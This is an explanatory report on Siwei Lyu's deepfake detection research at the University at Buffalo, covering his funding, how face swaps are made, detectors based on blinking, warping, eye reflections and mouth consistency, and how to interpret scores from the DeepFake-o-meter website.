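# Siwei Lyu's deepfake detection research at the University at Buffalo

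## Deepfakes, detectors and Lyu's laboratory

Siwei Lyu is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who builds methods for telling AI-generated faces, videos and voices from real recordings. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with a neural network so that a person seems to do or say something they did not. The word dates from late 2017, when a Reddit account named Deepfakes began posting pornographic videos made with face-swapping software. Lyu was already studying forged photographs by then, and in June 2018 Lyu's group published one of the first detectors for the new videos. A detector is a program that scores how likely a media file is to be fake. The software that makes deepfakes has improved so much since 2018 that a detector that worked well when it was released may not work well now.

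### Albany, Buffalo and the funders

Lyu did the early deepfake research at the University at Albany, another SUNY campus, before moving to Buffalo. Lyu finished a doctorate at Dartmouth College in 2005 and joined Albany after three years of postdoctoral research. Lyu's University at Buffalo biography gives the Albany years as 2008 to 2020, with Lyu as founding director of the Computer Vision and Machine Learning Lab. *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018), written when all three were at Albany, proposed detecting deepfakes by their missing blinks. Lyu was still at Albany when testifying on deepfakes to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 26 September 2019.

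Lyu founded and directs the Media Forensic Lab at Buffalo. SUNY's trustees made him a Distinguished Professor, the system's highest faculty rank, in April 2025 (University at Buffalo, *Siwei Lyu named SUNY Distinguished Professor*, 2025). He has also directed the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science since 1 January 2026 (University at Buffalo, *Siwei Lyu named director of Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science*, 2026), and he co-directs the Center for Information Integrity. He still publishes with Yuezun Li, a collaborator from Albany and first author of the blinking paper, who now works at Ocean University of China.

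Most of the money for this research has come from the US government. House witnesses must declare federal grants related to their testimony. In his *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*, Lyu (2019) declared $426,000 from the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for work under DARPA's Media Forensics program from 2016 to 2020. He also declared a $50,000 Google Faculty Research Award from 2019. The lab's funding page at the University at Buffalo lists the same DARPA contract at $448,000, without explaining the difference, and a second DARPA grant of $448,000 for 2020 to 2024 under a successor program, Semantic Forensics.

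The largest single grant on that page is $5 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF) for 2022 to 2024, to train people to recognize online deception. It followed a first phase of $750,000. Another NSF grant, for about $616,000, covers ways of fighting deepfakes other than detecting them, such as contaminating the images a forger would use for training. The University at Buffalo's *SaTC* project page dates that grant from October 2022 to September 2026. NSF's support for such topics has become less secure. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) reported that NSF terminated around 430 grants in April 2025, whose subjects included deepfake detection, but it did not name Lyu's grants.

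Google gave a further $65,000 for 2024 to 2025 to test how detectors perform outside the laboratory, and Facebook gave $100,000 for work on fake audio. Both sums are small compared with the federal grants. The $12.1 million total on the funding page is more than deepfake research received, because it also includes grants for robot grasping, GPS data and other unrelated projects going back to 2009.

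### Three kinds of fake video

In his written testimony in *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, Lyu (2019) distinguished three kinds of fake video, which differ in how much of the picture the model or software has to generate.

- In head puppetry, the generator synthesizes a person's whole head, which then copies the movements of somebody else's head in a source video.
- A face swap puts one person's synthesized face on another person's head while keeping the original expressions.
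- In a lip-sync deepfake, only the mouth region changes, to match words the person did not say.

Face swaps came first and spread fastest, because anyone could download free software for making them. In *DeepFake Detection*, Lyu (2020) nevertheless considered them the weakest of the three kinds for impersonation. People recognize each other partly by face shape and hairstyle, which a face swap doesn't change, so the forger needs two people who already look somewhat alike. Lyu expected the other two kinds to catch up and warned that detectors designed to find flaws in face swaps would probably fail on them.

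*Celeb-DF++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which Lyu co-authored, is a collection of fake videos for testing detectors. It uses eight face-swap methods, seven for "face-reenactment" (roughly head puppetry) and seven for "talking-face" video. Talking-face programs, which are closely related to lip-sync software, take an audio track and synthesize a face that speaks it.

### How a face swap works

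Most of the early detectors depend on something that goes wrong during a face swap. Here, the target is the person in the original video, and the donor is the person whose face will appear there. In *Celeb-DF*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) described the procedure behind most of the free tools and the flaws they saw in existing fakes.

1. The software finds the target's face in each frame of the video.
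2. It locates the facial landmarks, points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. The estimates wobble a little from one frame to the next, and the finished face can flicker as a result.
3. Using the landmarks, it shifts, rotates and scales the face into a standard position, centered and with the eyes level, and crops it.
4. A neural network synthesizes the donor's face with the target's expression. The new face is small, typically 64 or 128 pixels on a side, and often slightly off in color. Fine detail in skin and facial hair tends to disappear. If the training photographs contain few closed eyes, the new face may hardly blink.
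5. The software reverses step 3 and warps the new face back to the angle and size of the target's head. It then trims the face with a mask, an outline drawn from the landmarks. A badly fitting mask lets parts of the original face show through.
6. It smooths the edge where the new face meets the old frame. A visible seam may remain.

Step 5 also leaves a less obvious trace. The network always produces faces of one size, but heads in a video vary in size, so the software has to stretch or shrink the face to fit. Li and Lyu (2018) pointed out in *Exposing DeepFake Videos By Detecting Face Warping Artifacts* that this gives the face a different effective resolution from the hair, neck and background around it.

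The network in step 4 is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a face image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and its decoder rebuilds an image from the code. The forger trains one encoder for everybody and a separate decoder for each person. The encoder and the target's decoder learn to rebuild pictures of the target, and the same encoder and the donor's decoder learn to rebuild pictures of the donor. Training adjusts the network to reduce the pixel-by-pixel difference between each original and its copy, and it doesn't require photographs of the two people with matching expressions. Because one encoder serves both people, the code comes to hold what their faces share, such as expression, and each decoder supplies the identity. To make the swap, the forger encodes a frame of the target and runs the code through the donor's decoder.

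Deepfakes took little equipment to make even in 2019, when Lyu told Congress that a few good minute-long videos, several hours of training and an ordinary computer were enough. He priced the computer at about $1,000, plus $1,200 for a graphics card.

Many of the flaws can also be fixed, and Lyu's group deliberately fixed several. The fakes in existing test collections looked much worse than the ones circulating online, so good results on those collections meant little. For Celeb-DF, Li and colleagues generated faces at 256 pixels, twice the larger of the usual sizes, corrected the colors, redrew the mask and smoothed the landmarks over time to reduce flicker. They produced 5,639 fake videos of 59 celebrities this way.

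Newer generators such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 can skip this procedure. They generate the entire video from a written description, so software doesn't have to warp and blend a face into existing footage. Lyu (2026) wrote in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* that faces from current video models stay stable, without the flicker and the distortions around the eyes and jawline that once served as evidence of a deepfake.

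### What a detector measures

Detectors rely on cues, which are measurable features that differ between real and fake media. In some detectors, a researcher chooses the cue in advance and the program measures it. It may be a physiological cue, such as blinking or pulse, or a synthesis artifact, such as the blur left by resizing a face. For other detectors, developers train a neural network on many real and fake examples, and the network learns its own features for separating them. The two types overlap, since a neural network can also measure a cue that a researcher chose.

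A person can explain a named cue. Lyu noted in his 2020 review that journalists and courts usually want a reason along with a detector's score, and a network with self-learned features rarely provides one. But a named cue is useless against a fake that lacks it. Learned features can cover flaws that no researcher has thought of, though they may also be quirks of one training dataset.

With either family, a low score does not prove that a video is real, because someone may have altered it using older methods that the detector does not check for.

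Researchers usually report a detector's performance as AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random real clip. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. Suppose a detector scores three fakes at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three real clips at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two fakes score above all three real clips, and the third scores above two of them. Eight of the nine possible pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUC of about 0.89.

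To act on these scores, someone has to choose a threshold. At 0.5, the detector catches two of the three fakes but also flags the real clip at 0.6 as fake, which is a false positive. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive and still catches the same two fakes. The AUC is 0.89 either way because it depends only on the order of the scores. It would still be 0.89 if all six scores were halved, although a threshold of 0.5 would then catch nothing. This is convenient for ranking detectors, and Li and colleagues chose AUC for Celeb-DF partly because they then didn't have to calibrate every detector's scores on every dataset. AUC is much less useful to a reporter who has a single video with a score of 0.6.

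False positives do the most damage where fakes are rare. If 10 videos in 1,000 are fake and a detector flags 5% of the real ones, it raises about 50 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones. Social media platforms shrink and heavily compress uploaded videos, and Lyu warned in 2020 that this hides the traces of manipulation and causes detectors to flag more real videos.

### Generalization

The detection score in a paper's abstract usually comes from tests on fakes much like those the developers had. Detectors often do far worse on fakes from generators they were not trained on, and how well they do on these is called generalization. When Li and colleagues ran existing detectors on Celeb-DF, one version of a network called Xception had an AUC of 0.997 on the face swaps in FaceForensics++, which it was trained on, but 0.482 on Celeb-DF, slightly worse than guessing. None of the thirteen detector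 versions tested scored above 0.66 on Celeb-DF, even though its fakes were also face swaps, just better made.

Six years later, detectors had improved, but the same kind of problem remained. For Celeb-DF++, Li and colleagues tested 24 detectors trained on FaceForensics++. The detectors' average video-level AUC was 0.81 on the original Celeb-DF and 0.74 on the new collection, which contains fakes made by 22 methods. The best detector, Effort, reached 0.85. The researchers also retrained eight detectors on Celeb-DF's face swaps alone. Effort then scored at least 0.92 on each of seven other face-swap programs, so it did generalize to new face-swap methods. Its scores on other kinds of fake were generally lower and varied much more, from 0.77 to 0.98 on the seven face-reenactment programs and from 0.49 to 0.87 on the talking-face programs. The lowest score, on a program called SadTalker, was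 no better than guessing.

Fully generated video is harder still for many existing detectors. The Chinese news report *面部动作分析识别深度伪造准确率超95%* (刘, 2026) described a test on Sora 2 videos in which earlier detectors did little better than chance. A new method from an international team that included Germany's Max Planck Institute for Informatics detected nearly 95% of the same fakes. The team pretrained it on more than 450 hours of public video to predict how faces normally move during speech, and it flags videos whose facial movements differ too much from the prediction. The report does not give a false positive rate for the Sora 2 test.

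## Detectors based on blinking, eyes, warping and lips

Lyu's first deepfake detector counted blinks. He had spent weeks watching face swaps made by his own group and couldn't pinpoint why they looked wrong. According to Brandknew's *These New Tricks Can Outsmart Deepfake Videos—for Now*, he found the reason when he remembered that he lost staring contests as a child because unblinking faces made him uncomfortable. Li and colleagues put the resulting paper, *In Ictu Oculi*, online in June 2018 and presented a revised version at a conference in Hong Kong that December.

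### Why early fakes rarely blinked

Healthy adults blink every 2 to 10 seconds, and each blink lasts 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Li and colleagues estimate that a photograph taken at a random moment, with an exposure of 1/30 of a second, has about a 7.5% chance of showing closed eyes. The share is lower among photographs online because people mostly post ones with their eyes open. A face-swap network trained on those pictures has very few examples of closed eyes, so it doesn't learn to produce them reliably. When the person in the original video blinks, the new face's eyes may stay open.

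### How the detector finds a blink

The program first finds and aligns the face in every frame, much as face-swap software does, so that head movements interfere less with the measurement. It then crops a rectangle around each eye, 1.25 times as wide and 1.75 times as high as the box around the eye's landmarks, to include the whole eye.

Each crop goes into VGG16, a standard image-recognition network. Li and colleagues removed its last two layers, so it outputs a list of numbers describing the eye. A second network, an LSTM (long short-term memory), processes these lists frame by frame. At each frame, it adjusts how much of its memory of earlier frames to keep and how much new information to add. A final layer converts the LSTM's output into a probability that the eye is closed.

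The memory helps when a single frame is ambiguous, for instance because the eye is very small. If a blink has just ended, the eyes will probably stay open for the next few frames. If the lids haven't begun to close, a sudden "closed" reading is probably a mistake. The program counts a blink when the probability rises above 0.5 for fewer than seven frames.

No suitable video collection existed for training, so Li and colleagues downloaded 50 videos of about 30 seconds, each showing one person who blinks at least once. They labeled both eyes as open or closed in every frame, then used 40 videos for training and 10 for testing. They also trained VGG16 on an existing set of 2,425 still images of open and closed eyes.

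### What the 0.99 measures

Li and colleagues compared the detector with two simpler methods. One was VGG16 alone, judging each frame separately. The other was the eye aspect ratio, which needs only six landmarks per eye:

EAR = (|p2 − p6| + |p3 − p5|) / (2 × |p1 − p4|)

The bars stand for distances. Points p1 and p4 are the corners of the eye, p2 and p3 lie on the upper lid, and p6 and p5 lie below them on the lower lid. The ratio is the average opening of the eye divided by its width. An eye 30 pixels wide and 9 pixels open has a ratio of 0.3, and the ratio falls toward zero as the lids close. The ratio takes almost no computing, but it depends entirely on the landmarks, which software often misplaces.

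On the 10 test videos, which contain 32 blinks, the full detector had an AUC of 0.99, VGG16 alone 0.98 and the eye aspect ratio 0.79. These scores measure how well each method tells open eyes from closed ones, not how well it detects deepfakes, since the test videos were all real. Adding the LSTM to the single-frame VGG16 network raised the AUC by only 0.01.

The June version reported no real-versus-fake result, although the group had made 49 fake videos for the project. In the conference version, Li and colleagues compared those fakes with the 49 real interviews and presentations they were made from. The clips averaged 10 seconds. The detector counted 34.1 blinks a minute in the real videos and 3.4 in the fakes, and every fake fell below 10 a minute, the rate the researchers took as normal for a person. This is decent evidence that the fakes of early 2018 blinked too little. But Li and colleagues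 didn't report how many real clips also fell below 10, so the false positive rate is unknown, and they gave no AUC for telling real videos from fake. All the fakes also came from one program.

### Real people who don't blink

The false positive rate matters because a real person can go several seconds without blinking. The June version cites average rates of 17 blinks a minute at rest, 26 in conversation and 4.5 while reading (mistakenly written as "4.5 blinks/second"). Li and colleagues noted that politicians are probably reading in many of their videos.

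The following calculation is this report's, not Li and colleagues'. If blinks come at random times, at an average of r a minute, the chance of seeing none in t seconds is e^(−rt/60). The last column applies the cutoff of 10 blinks a minute to a 10-second clip, which fails if it contains fewer than two blinks.

| Real person's blink rate | No blink in 6 seconds | No blink in 30 seconds | Fewer than two blinks in 10 seconds |
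|---|---|---|---|
| 17 a minute (at rest) | 18% | 0.02% | 23% |
| 4.5 a minute (reading) | 64% | 11% | 83% |

These figures are rough because real blinks aren't perfectly random. Still, they suggest that the method needs fairly long clips and does badly on somebody reading a statement. The conference test also seems to have been easy, because at 34.1 blinks a minute, only about 2% of real 10-second clips would fall below the cutoff.

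### How soon fakes began to blink

Li and colleagues called blinking "a relatively easy cue" and warned that skilled forgers could add it with post-processing, or with better models and more training data. They proposed looking for unnaturally frequent blinking as well. In their slides for the December conference, they wrote that a simple fix would be to train the generator on frames taken from videos, which include closed eyes.

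By then, Lyu's team had already received deepfakes with more normal blinking. Schneier (2018), in *Detecting Fake Videos*, quoted an account in which anonymous emails linking to the videos on YouTube arrived a few weeks after the draft went online. That doesn't prove that the paper caused the improvement, since anyone who trained on video frames for other reasons would also have got better blinking. Either way, the cue was unreliable within months. In June 2019, Lyu wrote in The Conversation's *Detecting deepfakes by looking closely reveals a way to protect against them* that the latest deepfakes had adapted and that the group had moved on to examining the pixels of specific frames.

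A long clip without a single blink is still suspicious. A normal blink rate, however, is no evidence that a video is real.

### The pulse in a face swap

The June 2018 paper also mentioned breathing and pulse as signs of life that generators tend to miss. Pulse looked like a much harder cue to defeat, because viewers can't see it and forgers have little reason to add it. Each heartbeat slightly changes the amount of blood in the skin, which changes how much light the skin absorbs. Software can estimate a heart rate from the resulting color changes in a video of a face. Several research groups built detectors on the assumption that a face swap destroys this signal.

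That assumption no longer holds for good face swaps. The German research institute Fraunhofer HHI announced in *Deepfakes Now Have a Heartbeat* (2025) that high-quality deepfakes can have a detectable heartbeat. Its researchers filmed twelve people, recorded electrocardiograms for some of them, and made hundreds of face swaps from the footage. The heart rates they extracted from one set of swaps were off by 1.85 beats a minute on average, compared with 1.80 for the real videos.

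The pulse came from the person in the original footage, whose faint changes in skin color had carried over to the new face even though the software wasn't designed to preserve them. A plausible heart rate is therefore no longer good evidence that a face is real. The researchers suggested checking how blood flow varies across the face instead, and a preliminary detector that did this had an AUC of 0.87. Their study covers fakes driven by real footage. The result may not apply to videos generated from written descriptions, which have no original person whose pulse they could inherit.

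### Warping artifacts

Li and Lyu had moved away from physiological cues by November 2018. Their next detector identified deepfakes by the mismatch in resolution between a swapped face and its surroundings. The process of making a deepfake creates this mismatch, so adding photographs of closed eyes to the training data doesn't remove it.

Li and Lyu trained the detector without any deepfakes. Training a face-swap model took about 72 hours on a graphics card, so they imitated the damage on real photographs instead. They collected 24,442 face images from the internet. For half of the images in each training batch, the program aligned the face at a random scale, blurred it slightly and warped it back into place. It also varied the colors and the outline of the altered area so that the network wouldn't learn just one style of editing. Every input included some of the surroundings along with the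 face, because the network had to detect the difference between the two.

Li and Lyu tested four networks. The best overall, ResNet50, had an AUC of 0.974 on individual frames from UADFV, a set of 49 real and 49 fake videos. On DeepfakeTIMIT, it reached 0.999 when the generated faces were 64 pixels on a side and 0.932 when they were 128. VGG16 fell from 0.846 on the 64-pixel faces to 0.574 on the 128-pixel ones, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

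That drop points to the main weakness, which is that the cue fades as generators improve and produce larger faces that need less stretching. Fully generated video may lack the cue altogether. Li and Lyu left the effect of repeated video compression for later work.

A related detector from the group compared the head direction implied by the middle of the face with the direction implied by the whole face. Li and Lyu reported that it had an AUC of 0.890 on UADFV, but noted that the two directions may differ only slightly when the person faces the camera.

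### Reflections and pupils in still portraits

Checking for blinking or warping doesn't help detect portraits of people who don't exist. By 2020, generative adversarial networks (GANs) could produce such portraits convincingly, and people were using them as profile pictures for fake social media accounts. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to make images and the other to tell them from real photographs.

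In *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights*, Hu, Li and Lyu (2020) looked at reflections in the eyes. The cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, acts as a curved mirror. In a typical portrait both eyes face the camera and the lights are some distance away, so the two corneas reflect nearly the same scene. GAN-generated faces had no real scene to reflect, so the bright spots in their two eyes often differed in number, shape or position.

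Their program finds the circular edge of each cornea and keeps only the pixels that are much brighter than the iris. It then shifts one bright region onto the other and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. If 40 pixels overlap and the two regions together cover 80, the score is 0.5. Identical reflections score 1, and a low score suggests that a GAN generated the face.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on real portraits from a Flickr dataset and fake ones made by StyleGAN2, a leading face generator at the time. They found a clear separation between the scores of the two groups, but gave no AUC or error rate, so it's hard to say how well the method would have worked on a single photograph.

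The method also requires strict conditions. A lamp close to the face, or one visible to only one eye, can produce mismatched reflections in a real photograph, and the method can't be used when the eyes show no reflections. *GAN-generated Faces Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, likewise described these assumptions as strong. Eye cues can also disappear quickly. The survey noted that earlier GANs often left reflections out or drew them as a plain white blob, but StyleGAN2 had largely corrected this. Hu and colleagues expected mismatched reflections to be harder to fix by hand, but conceded that a forger could do it.

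The laboratory later replaced the fixed comparison rule with a neural network trained to compare the two eyes, in *Robust Attentive Deep Neural Network for Detecting GAN-Generated Faces* (2021). Guo, Hu and colleagues used irregularly shaped pupils as a cue in *Eyes Tell All* (2021), and attributed the irregular shapes to the GAN's lack of physiological constraints.

### Inconsistent mouths

In a lip-sync deepfake, the eyes and most of the face are real, so a detector has to look for evidence around the mouth. Many detectors check whether the lips match the sound, which works less well when the recording is noisy or the forger has synchronized the two carefully. Datta, Jia and Lyu (2024), in *Exposing Lip-syncing Deepfakes from Mouth Inconsistencies*, presented LIPINC, a detector that ignores the sound and compares the mouth in neighboring frames and in frames where it is in a similar position.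 A person's teeth, tongue and lips should look much the same in these frames, but lip-sync software often fails to keep them constant.

LIPINC picks five neighboring frames in which the mouth is open, then three frames with a similar mouth opening from elsewhere in the video. It also subtracts each selected frame from the next, which brings out changes in the edges of the lips and teeth. A neural network analyzes both the mouth images and these differences.

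During training, the program also measures how similar the network's features are across frames, as an average score s between 0 and 1. The penalty is −log s for a real clip and −log(1 − s) for a fake one. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 for a real clip and 2.3 for a fake one, so the network learns features that stay constant in real mouths and vary in fake ones. When Datta and colleagues removed this penalty, the AUC fell by 17% on both datasets they used for the comparison.

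They trained LIPINC on fakes made by one program, Wav2Lip. It had an AUC of 0.97 on other fakes from the same collection, 0.91 on a Korean collection and 0.87 on a new set of Wav2Lip videos. On face swaps from the Korean collection, its AUC was only 0.60 and 0.67. It also doesn't work on videos in which the lips don't move, or on videos too short to contain matching mouth positions. Comparing frames across the whole video mattered less than the basic idea suggests. Removing the three distant frames lowered the AUC by 4% or less, while removing the five neighboring ones lowered it by 14% and 25%.

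LIPINC's tests relied heavily on Wav2Lip, so they were a limited check of generalization. Datta, Jia and Lyu (2025), in *Detecting Lip-Syncing Deepfakes*, addressed this with 9,090 new fakes from five generation methods, two of them versions of Wav2Lip. They also built a successor, LIPINC-V2, which uses a transformer to relate parts of the mouth within each frame and then across frames. It was still trained only on Wav2Lip fakes, but it had an AUC of 0.97 on the new collection, 0.97 on the Korean lip-sync videos and 0.99 on the collection it had trained on. Two versions that also used the soundtrack did worse, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.63 on the new collection.

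Moderate compression made little difference, but heavy compression lowered LIPINC-V2's AUC on the new fakes from 0.97 to 0.76. Most of the other detectors that Datta and colleagues tested fell to about 0.60. The exception was AVAD, which looks for mismatches between sound and picture and reached 0.81. Compression blurs the teeth and lips that LIPINC-V2 examines, so a detector that also uses sound may be a better choice for heavily compressed video.

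## The DeepFake-o-meter

Most research detectors exist only as code that a reporter would struggle to install. The DeepFake-o-meter is the Media Forensic Lab's free website for running them. Anyone with an account can upload an image, video or sound recording, choose detectors made at Buffalo and elsewhere, and get a separate score from each.

### Requests from newsrooms

The lab built the site partly because so many people were sending Lyu files to check. In the University at Buffalo's *UB’s DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024), Lyu said that journalists, social media users and police often had to go through "someone like me" and couldn't get an answer quickly. By late 2023, news organizations were sending requests every week, according to the university's *For spotting deepfakes, journalists turn to AI expert Siwei Lyu* (2023). The university's *DeepFake O'Meter* describes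 the volume of requests as sometimes overwhelming.

One request came from the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), after a conservative activist shared images of Joe Biden and Kamala Harris apparently celebrating Donald Trump's indictment. Lyu ran them through several detectors, but the proof he gave AFP was Harris's hand, which seemed to have six fingers. In another case, a viral picture showed Senator Rand Paul at the US Capitol in a red bathrobe. The lab's software flagged the steps, which the forger had spliced in, but missed Paul's oddly curved thumb.

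Lyu and his students examine every file themselves and add their observations to the short report they send the journalist. They state only whether they found evidence of generative AI, as Dinki (2023) explained in *Journalists turn to AI expert Lyu to spot deepfakes*, and never declare a file real or fake. This distinction matters most when they find no evidence, because a good fake may leave no trace their software can detect.

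Lyu argues that a person should stay involved in checking files because people and software make different mistakes. Software can pick up signals that people miss, but it often lacks ordinary knowledge of how the world works, and for some files it can't give a definite answer. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, found some support for this. Two investigators with law enforcement experience judged images themselves and ran them through six free tools, not including the DeepFake-o-meter. The investigators did substantially better than every automated tool. But two professionals are a tiny sample, and an ordinary user may do much worse.

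Visible mistakes are also becoming less useful for spotting deepfakes. Lyu wrote in the University at Buffalo's *Deepfakes Are Getting Harder To Detect—and More Dangerous* in 2026 that the main defense would shift away from human judgment and that looking harder at pixels would no longer be enough. A person can still check where a file came from and whether the event happened.

### From version 1 to version 2

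Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) described the first version of the site in *DeepFake-o-meter*. They wanted to help researchers as well as the public, because published detectors differed so much in training data and hardware that comparing them was difficult. The site let researchers run several detectors on the same file, and developers could add their own.

Version 1 accepted a video of up to 50 megabytes or a YouTube link, and the video had to show only one person. The user received the results by email and needed a PIN code to download them. The results included a graph of the score for each frame, which could show which part of a clip was suspicious. Li and colleagues listed 11 detectors released between 2018 and 2020, including the lab's warping detector and two of the top performers from an international detection competition. *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service* (2022), a paper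 about a rival service, reported 12 a year later.

The site began taking public submissions in November 2023. *DeepFake-o-meter v2.0* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2024) described the new version, which added detectors for still images and sound. It had 18 detectors: six for images, seven for video and five for audio. Only DSP-FWA, an improved form of the warping detector, remained from the original 11. Five of the 18 came from Lyu's groups at Albany and Buffalo, and he co-wrote the paper behind another, LSDA.

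| File | Detectors in version 2 | Fakes they target |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Nodown, GLFF, HIFI, DMImageDetection, CLIP-ViT, NPR | Images from GANs or from diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise |
| Video | DSP-FWA, FTCN, SBI, AltFreezing, LSDA | Face swaps |
| Video | Wav2Lip-STA, LIPINC | Lip-sync deepfakes |
| Audio | RawNet2, RawNet3, LFCC-LCNN, RawNet2-Vocoder, Whisper | Synthetic voices |

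None of the seven video detectors was designed specifically to detect head puppetry or video generated entirely from a written description. Someone checking a Sora clip in 2024 would have had to rely on detectors built for other kinds of fakes.

### What happens to an uploaded file

1. The user logs in and uploads a file. An ordinary account allows 30 submissions a day and an advanced one 300.
2. The site recognizes the type of file and offers the matching detectors. The user picks one or more, and can follow a link to the research paper and code behind each. The user can also add background information, such as where the file came from, and decide whether to share it for research.
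3. The server puts the job in a queue. A job's priority is inversely proportional to how often its owner submits files, so a reporter with one urgent clip doesn't have to wait behind somebody testing hundreds.
4. When one of the server's eight graphics cards is free, the server starts the chosen detector in its own container. A container is a package that holds a program together with the software it needs, isolated from everything else on the machine. The detectors come from different research groups and often need incompatible software, so they couldn't easily share one installation.
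5. The result page shows a progress bar for each detector, then a percentage when it finishes. A more detailed page describes the method and, for some video detectors, gives results for individual frames.

Ju and colleagues measured average running times of about 30 seconds for images and audio and 90 seconds for video. Video takes longer because the software has to crop the face and analyze many frames.

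### Usage and new detectors

Between 8 February and 1 June 2024, 445 people submitted 4,091 files, or about nine each. Another 187 had registered but submitted nothing in that period. Visits came from 98 countries, with 41% from the United States and 11% from Germany. About half the users found the site through Google. Users chose the image and video detectors much more often than the audio ones. The site received more than 6,300 submissions between November 2023 and September 2024.

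The platform's home page, University at Buffalo's *DeepFake-o-meter*, announced the addition of five detectors on 24 November 2025: DIRE, SBI-Image and UIA-ViT for images, LipFD for video and RawNet2-Vocoder-v2 for audio. Not all were new methods, since DIRE was published in 2023. The page doesn't give the current number of detectors or any usage figures for 2025 and 2026, but it links to fact-checks that used the site. The Indian outlet Vishvas News used it on a video in December 2025, and AFP did the same in January 2026. Other users checked material from the 2025 India-Pakistan crisis.

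### How to read a score

Ju and colleagues explained that a detector's score reflects how closely a file resembles the real or fake examples in that detector's training data. A score of 70% does not mean that the file has a 70% chance of being fake. For that to be true, about 70 of every 100 files with that score would have to be fake, and that proportion depends on which files people upload.

This is also why detectors disagree. They were trained on different fakes and use different cues, so a file can strongly resemble one detector's training examples and not another's. For instance, LIPINC examines the mouth, so a low score from it is weak evidence against a face swap.

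Averaging the scores can therefore mislead. Suppose a user runs all seven video detectors from 2024 on a lip-sync deepfake, and the two lip-sync detectors return 90% while the five face-swap detectors return 10%. The average is 33%, which suggests the video is probably real, even though both lip-sync detectors flagged it.

Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), which mentions the DeepFake-o-meter, warned that percentages are hard to interpret without knowing a detector's training data and the date of its last update. The DeepFake-o-meter partly addresses this problem by linking to each detector's paper and code, but a reporter on deadline may not have the time or training to use them.

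The same guide described a University of Mississippi experiment in which journalists sometimes relied too much on detectors, especially when the result matched their first instinct. Offering several detectors could make this worse, because a user with a strong hunch can probably find one that supports it.

### How often an alarm is right

The share of flagged files that are actually fake depends on how common fakes are among the uploads. For example, a hypothetical detector might catch 90% of fakes, wrongly flag 10% of real files, and check 1,000 uploads.

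| Share of uploads that are fake | Fakes flagged | Real files flagged | Alarms that are right | Unflagged files that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 810 | 10 | 99% | 50% |

The detector is the same in every row. In the first row, only 50 files are fake, and the detector catches 45 of them. But it also flags 95 of the 950 real files, so 45 of its 140 alarms are correct.

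People rarely upload files at random. According to the University at Buffalo, users suspected that nearly 90% of the content they had uploaded by September 2024 was fake. They may often have been wrong, so the true share is unknown. If it was near 90%, the example suggests that half of the files the detector didn't flag would be fake, so low scores would be a bigger concern for users than false alarms. For a social media company scanning every upload, the share of fakes would probably be closer to that in the first row, or well below it.

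Running more detectors also raises the chance of a false alarm. If seven detectors each wrongly flag 10% of real videos, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given real video is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. Real detectors probably share some of their mistakes, which would lower the figure. Still, one high score among several low ones is much weaker evidence than it looks, unless it comes from the detector best suited to the file.

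### Tests of the platform

The best-known test of the DeepFake-o-meter used a single recording, a January 2024 robocall in which a fake Biden voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. Tuquero (2024) ran the recording through four free tools for *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, an article on the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The DeepFake-o-meter, which hadn't officially launched, gave a 69.7% likelihood that AI had generated the recording. AI or Not rated the voice "likely human", and PlayHT's tool returned an error. ElevenLabs' tool, which checks only for audio made with the company's own software, gave a 2% likelihood, even though the man who made the robocall had confirmed using ElevenLabs.

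The University at Buffalo later cited this result as showing that the DeepFake-o-meter was the most accurate of the four. It was the most accurate on that recording, but the test included no real recordings, so it didn't measure how often the site would flag a genuine voice as fake. PolitiFact also didn't specify which of the site's audio detectors produced the score.

The ElevenLabs result also shows that scores can be unstable. The security company Pindrop reported 84% from the same ElevenLabs tool, possibly using a different copy of the robocall. Lyu said compression may be one cause. A journalist should therefore try to get the original file instead of a copy that has passed through several platforms.

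*Benchmarking and Cross-Platform Evaluation of Public Deepfake Detection Models* describes a somewhat broader test, which compared the DeepFake-o-meter with Deepware, another free scanner, on 20 viral videos of politicians and celebrities, half of them fake. The DeepFake-o-meter's scores varied extremely between its detectors. The share of fakes it caught depended heavily on whether the researchers counted an intermediate "Suspicious" label as a detection. They reported frequent false positives but concluded that few real videos were misclassified overall, so the method of combining scores seems to have mattered greatly. With only ten fakes, each one changes the detection rate by 10 percentage points.

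*Deepfake-O-Meter*, a short assessment from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, rated the site's accuracy as high on AI-generated images but very low on images altered with AI, though it gave no figures. The pattern is plausible because developers trained most of the 2024 image detectors on fully generated pictures, and an altered photograph may be almost entirely real.

None of these tests is large enough to establish a reliable error rate for the platform. Paid detectors aren't necessarily better. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), a study of real political deepfakes, measured accuracy below 65% for four commercial tools, although several companies advertise 98% or 99%.

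The lab's home page describes the detectors as research prototypes that may give inaccurate or inconsistent results, and Lyu said in 2024 that the lab doesn't "make strong claims about the uploaded content". Ju and colleagues planned to test the detectors thoroughly on real-world files and to help users choose among them. That would address the main problem, that a user with a suspicious file often doesn't know what kind of fake it might be.

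### Other free open-source platforms

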